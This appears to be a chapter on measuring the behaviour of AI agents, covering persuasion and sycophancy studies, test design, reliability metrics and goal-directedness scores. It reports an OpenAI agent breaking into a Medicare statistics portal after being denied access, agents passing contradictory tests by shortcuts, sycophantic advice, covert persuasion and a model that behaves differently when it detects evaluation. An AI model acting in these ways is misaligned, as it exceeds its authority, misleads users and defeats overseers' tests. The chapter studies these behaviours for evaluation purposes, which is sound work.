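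In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Throughout, the researchers told the models to persuade, so they were measuring a *capability*, which is what an agent can do when it fully applies itself, as distinct from what it tends to do. Persuasion is also an effect on the listener, so researchers still have to find the conduct that causes it. The speed and volume of the models' writing mattered a great deal. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a model to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation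 fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false. The share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up. The accuracy of an agent's claims is a strong candidate for measurement because the audience can't be relied on to notice false claims and the donation total doesn't show them. A fact-checker can find them, and a developer can work to reduce them.

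Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much agents would shift opinion in everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters from three American states. After the voters had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

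Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so covert argument may have had no effect on this question. It did produce a small shift of 0.034 standard deviations on a scale combining three questions, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

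The models were not to blame. In a separate experiment, both of the models on the platform moved people by more than half a standard deviation in one direct conversation about basic income. But on the platform the subject came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered it. This was after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. A simple formula separates how many people a message reaches from how much it moves them:

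average effect = share of people reached × effect on those reached

The covert instruction raised the share of people who received at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points, and Velez and colleagues estimate that it moved those people by 0.068 standard deviations. The product, about 0.035, matches the overall result apart from rounding. Reaching everyone would have roughly doubled the effect, but the open conversation would still have been about five times as strong. The most likely reason is that passing remarks persuade less than sustained argument. Sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words in the covert conversations, compared with 212 in the open one.

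Timing may also exaggerate the gap. Participants answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, while a covert remark might have been weeks old. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants after five to ten months, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Agreeable advice

People may rarely discuss basic income with chatbots, but they bring up their personal problems unprompted. The concern in those conversations is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users excessively. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided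 with the writer in 51% of cases. The eleven included GPT-4o, which is now old, so these rates may not hold for current models.

The experiments on users have aged better because they compare two kinds of advice rather than two products. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that researchers had made either sycophantic or not. After eight turns, those with the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Two further experiments asked 1,605 people to imagine themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. Sycophantic replies raised their sense of being right by 62% and 43%, and lowered their willingness to make amends by 28% and 21%. It made no significant difference whether the reply was warm or neutral in tone, or whether participants believed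 a person or an AI had written it. All these figures are for stated intentions, and some people who say they won't apologise do so later.

A developer who chose between the two models by user satisfaction would pick the one that left people less willing to apologise. In an earlier version of the paper, under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. These ratings also leave out the other person in the quarrel, who may never get an apology.

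### Exceeding authority

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent caused trouble for the Australian government, which had never agreed to use it. The agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It accessed both public and non-public files, but the prime minister said it was not believed to have reached personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

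OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. It emailed the Australian government on 10 September. The government closed the portal, moved the data to more secure systems and began an inquiry. "It wasn't asked to," said the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

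The task was harmless, and an assessor who saw only the finished summary of medical spending might have given the agent full marks. The fault was that the agent did not stop when it was denied access. A researcher can look for this behaviour in past trajectories, or test for it by putting a locked file between an agent and its goal and recording whether the agent stops, asks for permission or finds a way round. The incident shows that agents can behave this way, but we can't infer from it how often they do, especially when they have the usual safeguards.

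### Ranking the candidates

Persuasion would rank near the top if researchers ordered properties by the size of their effects in the laboratory. The small covert effect shows why they also need to know how often the relevant situation arises outside the laboratory. Velez and colleagues recommend that future evaluations measure how often persuasive content reaches users as well as how persuasive it is.

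The same arithmetic applies to the school's agent. Suppose that it lies to the clerk in 20% of tests in which a lie would save money, but that only 2% of real orders offer such a chance. It then lies in about 4 of every 1,000 orders. If it also misreads the delivery date in 5% of all orders, or 50 of every 1,000, the misreading may deserve attention first, unless one lie does more than 12.5 times as much damage as one misread date.

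By this reasoning, sycophancy should rank higher, because advice is one of the most common uses of chatbots and the models that Cheng and colleagues tested were sycophantic without being told to be. Covert persuasion should rank lower, but not last, because a shift of one point could decide a close election and a company could instruct its chatbot to push harder than this one did. Pushing harder would increase the risk of discovery, though. Even the restrained version led users to rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and made them slightly less willing to recommend it.

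Averages are a poor guide to properties such as staying within one's authority, where a single failure can be serious. The Medicare breach was one event among billions of runs, but it led to a national inquiry. Averages can also mislead when one agent's conduct changes what others do. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments and mathematical models in which a small share of very simple bots changed how well a whole group of people coordinated or cooperated. Those bots followed fixed rules, so the result may not carry over to agents built on language models, but it is a reason to study cooperation even where each agent's direct effect looks small.

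### Eight properties

The table lists eight properties that meet the criteria in at least some settings.

| Property | Who is affected | What a researcher would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Goal pursuit | The person who set the task, and anyone in the way | Whether the agent keeps going, changes its approach or gives up as obstacles grow |
| Openness to influence | Buyers, and sellers who compete on price and quality | Whether a banner or the order of search results changes its choice when the offers stay the same |
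| Consistency | People with similar cases who may get different treatment | How much its actions vary between repeated runs, or between two wordings of one request |
| Response to feedback | Users, and the people they are in dispute with | Whether it corrects a real mistake, and whether it abandons a sound judgement when a user objects |
| Honesty | Anyone who relies on what it writes | How often its statements conflict with known facts or with its own trajectory |
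| Staying within authority | Owners of systems and data, and whoever answers for the agent | Whether it stops, asks or finds a way round when it lacks permission |
| Cooperation | Other agents, their owners and people who share a resource with them | Whether it keeps an agreement when breaking it would pay |
| Spread of conduct between agents | Everyone who depends on a group of agents | Whether an agent takes up a shortcut after seeing another agent use it |

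Persuasion has no separate row because it is an effect that an agent can produce by honest or dishonest means. Sycophancy falls mostly under response to feedback, although an agent can also flatter a user who has given no feedback.

A score on one row can be hard to interpret without the others, because the properties interact. The school wants its agent to persist when a supplier's website freezes, but in the Medicare case an agent persisted past an obstacle that was there to keep it out. A high score for goal pursuit is therefore desirable only if the agent also respects the limits of its authority.

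### Who chooses

The people involved with the school's agent would rank the properties in the table differently. The manager cares most about goal pursuit and about whether sellers can manipulate the agent into a bad purchase. The company that sells the agent has to care about whatever makes schools renew their subscriptions. The clerk would put honesty first, but is not a customer. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers may have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because users prefer it. If developers and users alone choose what to measure, harm to third parties may go unmeasured for a long time.

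Yulu Pi's *Governing the rise of interactive AI will require behavioral insights* (AIhub, 2026) suggests inviting the communities that AI affects to help shape the research. Pi argues that these communities often raise risks that experts miss, and that a single evaluation before release can miss harms that build up over months. The article doesn't test this, but a supplier's clerk, for example, might say that an occasional lie matters less than having to answer the same question about delivery dates from forty schools' agents every morning, a burden that neither the school nor the company would have thought to measure.

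Choosing a property to measure can also change the agents themselves, and Cherep and colleagues want it to. They propose that developers turn the result of a behavioural test into a training signal or a constraint, so that a finding about honesty, for example, could lead to a more honest agent. Developers would then test the new version on situations that were not in its training. Meanwhile, researchers would keep examining agents already in use to discover properties that nobody had thought to measure.

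Developers may improve an agent's score without improving its conduct. A measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. User approval may already be such a measure. Cheng and colleagues warned in 2025 that training models to match users' immediate preferences can make the models more sycophantic.

A measure of honesty could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the company trains the school's agent to make no false statements about rival suppliers. The agent might learn to write, truthfully, that "other suppliers offer free delivery", and leave out that their total price is higher. It would get a perfect score for avoiding false statements, but the clerk would still give a discount under a false impression. Testing the agent in new situations would not reveal this if researchers counted only false statements. A researcher who remembered that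 the original concern was the clerk would also check what the clerk believed after reading the email.

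## Designing a test that reveals the property

A program wrongly treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. Its tests cover 1900, 2000 and 2024, and it fails the one for 1900. Agent A repairs it by adding a special case for 1900. Agent B adds the missing rule, that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Both programs now pass every test, but Agent A's still treats 2100 as a leap year.

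Cherep and colleagues use a code-repair case of this kind to state the problem formally. Let π be an agent's policy, M(π) its score on some measure of success, and φ(π) the property a researcher cares about, here whether the agent makes general repairs. M fails to *identify* φ if there are two policies for which

M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B).

A behavioural test adds another measure, B, which researchers derive from the agents' trajectories. It has to separate the two policies:

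if φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B), then B(π_A) ≠ B(π_B).

For B, Cherep and colleagues suggest features of the edits, such as their size or the complexity of their branching. These are easy to compute but can mislead, since both leap-year repairs may be one line long. A more direct measure is to run each repaired program on years the tests left out, such as 1800 and 2100.

The condition on B allows B to differ even when the property is the same. A complete copy of each trajectory would therefore satisfy the condition, but a researcher would learn nothing from it. A useful B should also stay the same when trajectories differ only in irrelevant ways, such as the names an agent gives its variables.

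*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) turned the code-repair case into an experiment. It altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, and told agents to follow the specification. No honest solution can pass such tests, so every pass reveals a shortcut. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set of realistic repairs, but only 2.9% in a comparable set of short, self-contained problems. The model is now old and its rates are only of historical interest, but the design still works because it separates passing the tests from following the specification.

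### Three ways to find the difference

Cherep and colleagues propose three ways to get a measure like B. One is to read the agent's chain of actions and infer the aims, constraints or rules of thumb behind it. Developers often read a few trajectories already, but a small sample is unreliable and makes it easy to find what one expects.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) evaluates trajectories systematically. Its agents handled requests from simulated customers of an airline and an online shop, under written company policies. A run counted as an ordinary success if the task ended in the right state. Under a stricter score, the trajectory also had to pass six checks. Four tested whether the agent's actions followed the policy, whether its statements matched the policy, whether its statements matched the data it had retrieved, and whether it had performed the actions it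 claimed. The other two tested whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and whether it answered the customer's questions.

Between 27% and 78% of the ordinary successes, depending on the model and setting, failed at least one check. In the shop, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on ordinary success (68% against 61%) but lower on the stricter score (16% against 27%). Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter score treats every violation as equally disqualifying, so a slightly wrong description of a refund rule counts as much as a forbidden refund.

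Reading shows what an agent did, but not what it would have done under different conditions. The next method is therefore to vary the environment while holding everything else constant. The altered code tests did this, and online shopping experiments do it with prices and ratings. Cherep and colleagues complain that most test environments are either realistic but hard to interpret, or easy to interpret but artificial. They favour making controlled changes to realistic ones. They also want to know whether a tendency carries over between settings that pose the same underlying choice, such as whether an agent that avoids risk when shopping also avoids it when investing.

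The remaining method is to test agents together, because an agent that is cautious alone may take risks when it has competitors. The school's agent might check every delivery date in a quiet week but stop checking when forty other agents are trying to buy the last boxes of glue. These experiments are harder to design because each agent's behaviour depends on which others are present, and even ten kinds of agent can form 45 different pairs and 120 different groups of three.

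### Whether existing methods are enough

A defender of benchmarks could say that the leap-year tests were bad and that adding 2100 would fix them. Cherep and colleagues largely agree. The dispute is partly about words, because a good behavioural test can become a benchmark, as *ImpossibleBench* did. The substantive disagreement is about what has to happen first, since somebody has to notice that two successful agents differ before anyone can write the test that separates them. Robotics researchers met this problem before language-model agents existed. In a 2021 study that Cherep and colleagues cite, controllers that could only switch motors fully on or fully off matched conventional ones on standard benchmarks, although such switching can damage a real robot.

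Cherep and colleagues treat the idea that a well-designed reward is enough to produce intelligent behaviour as a claim about learning. Even if a reward produces good conduct in training, the total reward doesn't show how the agent earned it or what the agent will do elsewhere. If the school's agent is rewarded for getting cheap glue delivered on time, it can earn the same amount whether it lies or is honest. A penalty for lies would separate the two cases, but only if someone could already detect the lies. Replacing one score with a list of several leaves the same problem. Two policies can match on every score and still use different strategies, and someone must work out how to measure a property before adding it to the list.

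Conduct is often the best guide to what will happen when conditions change, so even people who care only about outcomes have a reason to study it. For example, someone who sees Agent A's special case for 1900 can predict the failure in 2100.

A more troubling objection is that the identification argument also applies to behavioural tests. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out that any test observes a finite set of situations, and that policies which agree in all of them may differ elsewhere, which is especially likely if an agent can tell when it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this by training a small language model that complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation but behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. B can therefore narrow down the policies an agent might have, but can't single one out. Narrowing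 them down is still worthwhile, and Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can find failures and establish limits on how an agent behaves within the tested conditions. A researcher should name those conditions when reporting the result.

### Planning a test

In the example of the lie to the supplier's clerk, the researcher first states the property precisely: the school's agent makes false claims about rival suppliers when such claims could get it better terms. The researcher then states what would count against this. If the agent makes false claims just as often when they can't get it better terms, it may be careless with facts, but the researcher has no evidence that it lies for gain.

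The researcher builds copies of the suppliers' websites on which no rival offers free or guaranteed delivery, so any claim by the agent that one does is false. In the test condition, a scripted clerk writes, "I can match another supplier's delivery terms." In the control condition, the clerk writes, "I can't match another supplier's delivery terms." Because both messages mention rivals, the mention alone is unlikely to explain a difference in false claims between the conditions.

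Controls matter even when a test has only one group of agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked experienced developers to judge code that agents had written. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the contributions that passed the automated tests, after an adjustment for noise in their decisions. LeadDev reports that the researchers had included human-written code, already known to be good, in the blind review. Without this control, the rejections could have meant either that the agents' code was poor or that the reviewers were harsh.

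A computer then randomly assigns each run to one of the two clerks. The researcher should also vary anything the conclusion shouldn't depend on, such as the product, the prices and the clerk's name. If every run involves glue, for example, the finding might not apply to other products.

Changing one setting at a time can mislead when its effect depends on the other settings. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents scientific tasks and tried every combination of five settings: the information in the instructions, the use of written reasoning, the request to check the answer, the time limit and the size of the model. There were 432 combinations across four tasks, each run five times. Extra time led more runs to finish with every model, but it lowered the average score with the two smaller models and raised it with the largest. A researcher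 who tested only one size of model could therefore have been wrong about how extra time affects the score at another size.

Everything else in the frame has to stay fixed, including the model version, the scaffold and the tools. The researcher should also restore the notes file before each run, because if the agent writes "claimed a rival offer, got free delivery" after one run and reads it before the next, the runs are no longer independent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add that a change to the prompt, model, tools or workflow can invalidate earlier evidence, and that the affected parts need retesting.

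The researcher should also settle the scoring rules before anyone reads the results, including whether "other suppliers may be more flexible" counts as a false claim. The person or language model scoring the emails should not see which message the clerk sent. The rules must also cover runs in which the agent crashes or never replies. Unfinished runs are common. In tests by Wiedmann and colleagues, 42% of configurations finished in some runs but not in others. If the agent gives up more often when the clerk refuses to match offers, dropping unfinished runs would leave the two conditions with different sets of orders. It is safer to report false claims as a share of all runs assigned to each condition, alongside the number of unfinished runs.

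### How many runs

Suppose the agent makes a false claim in 50% of control runs, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 60% when a false claim could benefit the agent. The 50% rate is a pessimistic guess, but it is sensible for planning because yes-or-no results vary most when the rate is near 50%. A test with enough runs to detect this rise also has enough to detect a ten-point rise from a lower rate.

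The *power* of a test is its probability of detecting a difference of a given size if that difference exists. For 80% power, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of independent runs in each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The figure 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the power. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.6, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 runs in each condition. Rounding up to 400 leaves a small margin. Detecting a rise of five points, to 55%, would take about 1,560 runs in each condition.

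These figures assume independent runs, but researchers often run the agent several times on the same item, such as one order with its own product and prices. The results of those runs tend to be similar, because some orders produce the behaviour nearly every time and others hardly ever do. The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, measures this similarity. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks rather than from the agent's inconsistency on the same task, and warns against pooling repeated runs as if they were independent.

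With m runs on each item, the researcher has to multiply the number of runs by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 10 runs per order and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The researcher now needs about 1,480 runs in each condition, spread over 148 orders. With two runs per order, 520 runs on 260 orders would be enough, so writing new orders is usually a better use of effort than repeating old ones.

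That calculation applies when each condition uses different orders. Because the clerk's message has two versions, every order can appear in both conditions, so differences between orders largely cancel out. If the effect is about the same size for every order, fewer than 400 runs per condition could be enough.

A correlation of 0.3 is plausible. Wiedmann and colleagues found correlations of 0.39 for all finished runs and 0.46 for runs that made a genuine attempt, although they compared repeats of a configuration rather than of an order. More than half of the variation in scores therefore came from differences between repeats of the same configuration. Averaging over five runs raises the share of variation due to real differences between configurations from 46% to about 81%, which fits their estimate that about five runs are enough, on average, to tell configurations apart.

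Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, made a similar calculation for a benchmark of 500 software faults. Detecting a two-point improvement would typically take nine passes through the benchmark for each agent, or 4,500 trajectories, and detecting a one-point improvement would take 36 passes. Every pass uses the same 500 faults, so these numbers account for the agent's randomness but not for the possibility that other faults would give a different result.

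### Consistency as a property

Run-to-run variation makes it harder for researchers to compare two conditions, but it also matters in itself. An agent that makes a careful purchase for a school in August and a reckless one in January is inconsistent, regardless of its average performance.

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 trajectories and found that an unchanged agent's scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst passes. Results still varied when the model was set always to choose the most probable next word, because small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can still change that choice. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while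 the second searched a whole directory and fixed the fault.

A common measure of consistency is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. Researchers estimate it by running each task more than k times, finding the share of possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded, and averaging over tasks. If 8 of 10 runs succeed, for example, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 for that task is 62%. Pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, is usually higher.

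If runs are independent, an agent with a 90% chance of success on each run has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. A school that uses the agent to place eight separate orders a term should therefore expect at least one failure in more than half of its terms.

The same multiplication can be badly wrong for repeated attempts at one task, because very different agents can have the same 90% average. One agent might always succeed at nine-tenths of tasks and always fail at the rest, so its chance of eight successes in a row on a randomly chosen task is 90%. Another might have a 90% chance on every task, which makes its chance of eight in a row 43%. Bjarnason and colleagues found an agent that succeeded in 63.5% of attempts. Raising that average to the fifth power predicts a pass^5 of 10%, but the measured value was 49.1% because the agent reliably succeeded at some tasks. A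 lack of independence can also make outcomes worse for users. If eight schools receive the same faulty update, all eight orders may go wrong together, so Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying reliabilities unless there is evidence of independence.

A single measure can combine success and good conduct. In the shop that Cao and colleagues studied, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of single attempts, and it succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of tasks. The second figure fell to 24% when every attempt also had to pass the six checks on conduct.

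### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats consistency as one of four dimensions of reliability and divides the four into twelve metrics. The dimensions come from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where an average success rate would never be enough for approval.

| Dimension | Procedure | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
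| Consistency | Run each task five times | Agreement in outcomes; similarity in the mix of actions; similarity in their order; stability of cost and time |
| Robustness | Repeat the tasks with tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions | Success rate under each kind of change, divided by the normal rate and capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Ask the agent after each task how confident it is that it succeeded | Calibration (80% confidence should mean 80% success); discrimination (higher confidence in successes than in failures); the Brier score, which combines them |
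| Safety | Check trajectories against rules, using a language model | Share of tasks without a violation; severity of the violations that occur |

Agreement in outcomes is (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the metric is meant to be separate from ability. Five runs are few for this purpose, since an agent that succeeded or failed by the toss of a coin would average 0.2 instead of 0.

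Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. They report safety separately because an average across dimensions could hide a rare disaster. Their safety score is one minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity, so a rare disaster could still lower it only slightly, and a school would also want to see the worst case.

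They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended research tasks, and on a corrected set of 26 airline-service tasks. Success rates rose steadily, while reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Even recent models had inconsistent outcomes, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

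Most agents coped well with failed tools and changed data formats, but some did markedly worse when the instructions were merely reworded. Calibration improved in recent models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where agents got better at estimating how often they would fail but not at predicting which tasks they would fail. The newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

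These results come from two benchmarks, each run with only one scaffold, so another scaffold could produce a different profile. The finding on the agents' resilience to faults is probably the least secure, because the tests covered only a limited range of disruptions.

Two agents with the same success rate can need very different supervision. If the school's agent always fails on orders from overseas suppliers, the manager can place those herself, but if it fails on a random tenth of orders, she has to check them all. Greater capability could eventually remove this problem, since Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from that point.

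Another objection is that reliability is not always desirable. A brainstorming assistant that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but not very useful, and an agent that varies its route may get past obstacles that stop a rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues therefore let users weight the dimensions or leave some out. Pan and colleagues would add two more for agents that act on the world or keep a memory: whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure, and whether they can audit and constrain what the agent does over time. For the school, the first might mean whether the manager can still cancel an order after the agent has paid.

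## Measuring how strongly an agent pursues a goal

Suppose the school's agent reports that nobody can deliver sixty glue sticks by 2 September. It may have searched both suppliers' websites, written to the clerk and run out of options, or it may have read one page and stopped. Both runs count as failures, but the manager would want to know which happened.

*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a goal explains an agent's actions, and researchers have two main ways of measuring it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, calculate how much better a goal predicts an agent's actions than chance does. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, calculate how much of its ability an agent uses when given a goal. An agent that has little ability but uses all of it would score low by the first method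 and high by the second.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues start from Dennett's intentional stance. Their example is another mouse, in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right, and the mouse can tell which. It moves one way and either gets the cheese or doesn't. The researcher proposes a goal by writing a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, here +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

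The next step is to work out how a mouse with this goal would behave. It would be too strict to assume that it always succeeds, because an agent can pursue a goal clumsily. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility the mouse could achieve and, for each one, take the most random behaviour that achieves it. "Most random" means having the highest entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. This choice avoids building in habits that the goal doesn't imply. For a single decision, all these behaviours follow one formula:

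p(action) = exp(β × utility of the action) / sum of exp(β × utility) over all actions

β measures how reliably the mouse acts on the goal. At β = 0, the mouse picks actions at random, and as β grows, it chooses the better action more often. The researcher looks for the β that best predicts the mouse's actions.

Suppose it moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so that its average utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The best β makes the formula give 0.8 as well:

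exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)) = 0.8

The solution is β = log 2, using natural logarithms, because 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. To judge the prediction, the researcher averages the logarithm of the probability it gave to each move the mouse made. This comes to 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss would give every move a probability of one half, for an average of log 0.5 = −0.69. The difference between the two is the mouse's *maximum entropy goal-directedness*:

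−0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese is perfectly predictable from the goal, so its score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as how much evidence each observation provides for goal-directed behaviour over random behaviour. This evidence adds up across observations, so after 24 moves by the 80% mouse, the total would typically be about 4.6 nats. That means the recorded moves are about 100 times as probable if the mouse is pursuing the goal as they are if it is choosing by coin toss.

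The same calculation gives some less obvious results for other mice:

| What the mouse does | Average utility | Best β | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | Infinite | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.6 | log 2 | 0.19 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids the cheese 80% of the time | −0.6 | −log 2 | 0.19 |
| Always avoids the cheese | −1 | Minus infinity | 0.69 |

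A mouse that always goes right is easy to predict, but knowing where the cheese is doesn't help predict it, so its score is zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because always missing the cheese is no more likely to happen by accident than always finding it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a researcher who dislikes this result can make the score negative for any behaviour that does worse than chance.

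Doubling the utilities to +2 and −2 doesn't change the result, because the best β halves and the predictions stay the same. This property, *scale invariance*, matters because researchers choose the size of the utilities, and their choice has nothing to do with how much the mouse wants cheese. Older methods without an adjustable β lack this property. With β fixed at 1, the average log probability for the perfect mouse would be −0.13 under the original utilities and −0.018 under the doubled ones, so the mouse would seem to pursue the goal more strongly when the utilities are doubled.

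The score can't fall below zero. Its maximum is the sum, over all decisions, of the natural logarithm of the number of available actions. This maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two actions and 6.9 for ten such choices. A long task can therefore have a higher score than a short one, so a researcher comparing the two might want to divide each score by its maximum.

Researchers often don't know which goal to test, but they can search a whole class of utility functions and report the highest score. In the cheese example, only three cases matter: the agent wants the cheese, wants to avoid it or is indifferent to it. In larger problems, the class might include every utility function a neural network can express. The search may then miss the best one, so the result is only a lower bound on the highest score.

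The class of utility functions must not be too broad. If it includes functions over the agent's own actions, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because one can say that its goal was to do exactly that. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think there is little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. For the school's agent, a researcher would define utility over results such as the price and the delivery date.

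The calculation requires running different policies in the environment, so the school's old order records would not be enough. MacDermott and colleagues tried the method only in a small simulated grid, and warn that it may take too much computation in large problems. The score also mixes effort with ability. The 80% mouse would score 0.19 whether it was desperate for cheese but had a poor sense of smell, or had a good sense of smell but did not care much about cheese.

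### How much of its ability an agent uses

Everitt and colleagues designed their measure to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (predicted − random)

"Actual" is the agent's average performance, "random" is the performance of a random policy, and "predicted" is what the agent would achieve if it fully used its abilities. A score of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and 1 means it does as well as it can. A score above 1 means the researcher has underestimated the agent's abilities.

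As an illustration, an agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, which are 9.3, 8.9, 8.3, 5.7 and 5.3 cm high. The best tower is 18.2 cm, and two blocks picked at random average 15.0 cm. The agent can only measure the blocks imprecisely, and separate tests of its measuring suggest that it should average 18.0 cm. In fact it averages 16.8 cm, because it sometimes starts building before it has measured every block. Its score is

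(16.8 − 15.0) / (18.0 − 15.0) = 1.8 / 3.0 = 0.6

Another agent also averages 16.8 cm, but it is worse at measuring and could not be expected to do better than 17.0 cm. Its score is 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.9, which is higher than the first agent's because it uses more of its ability.

Everitt and colleagues gave language models four tasks of this kind in a simulated world of blocks. In the information-gathering task, the model could take any number of measurements before building a two-block tower. Each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Averaging 25 measurements cuts the typical error to a fifth. In the cognitive-effort task, the model was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which takes thought because the number of possible divisions grows quickly with the number of blocks. In the third task, it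 also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The fourth task combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

In one study, researchers predicted what a model could do on a larger task by testing each component of the task separately. To test measuring, they asked the model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the larger task, adding errors of the same size to the true heights and choosing the blocks with the greatest estimated heights.

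The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All of these models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Most models did not fully use their abilities, even with five blocks or fewer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. The length of the text the models had to keep track of did not explain the drop.

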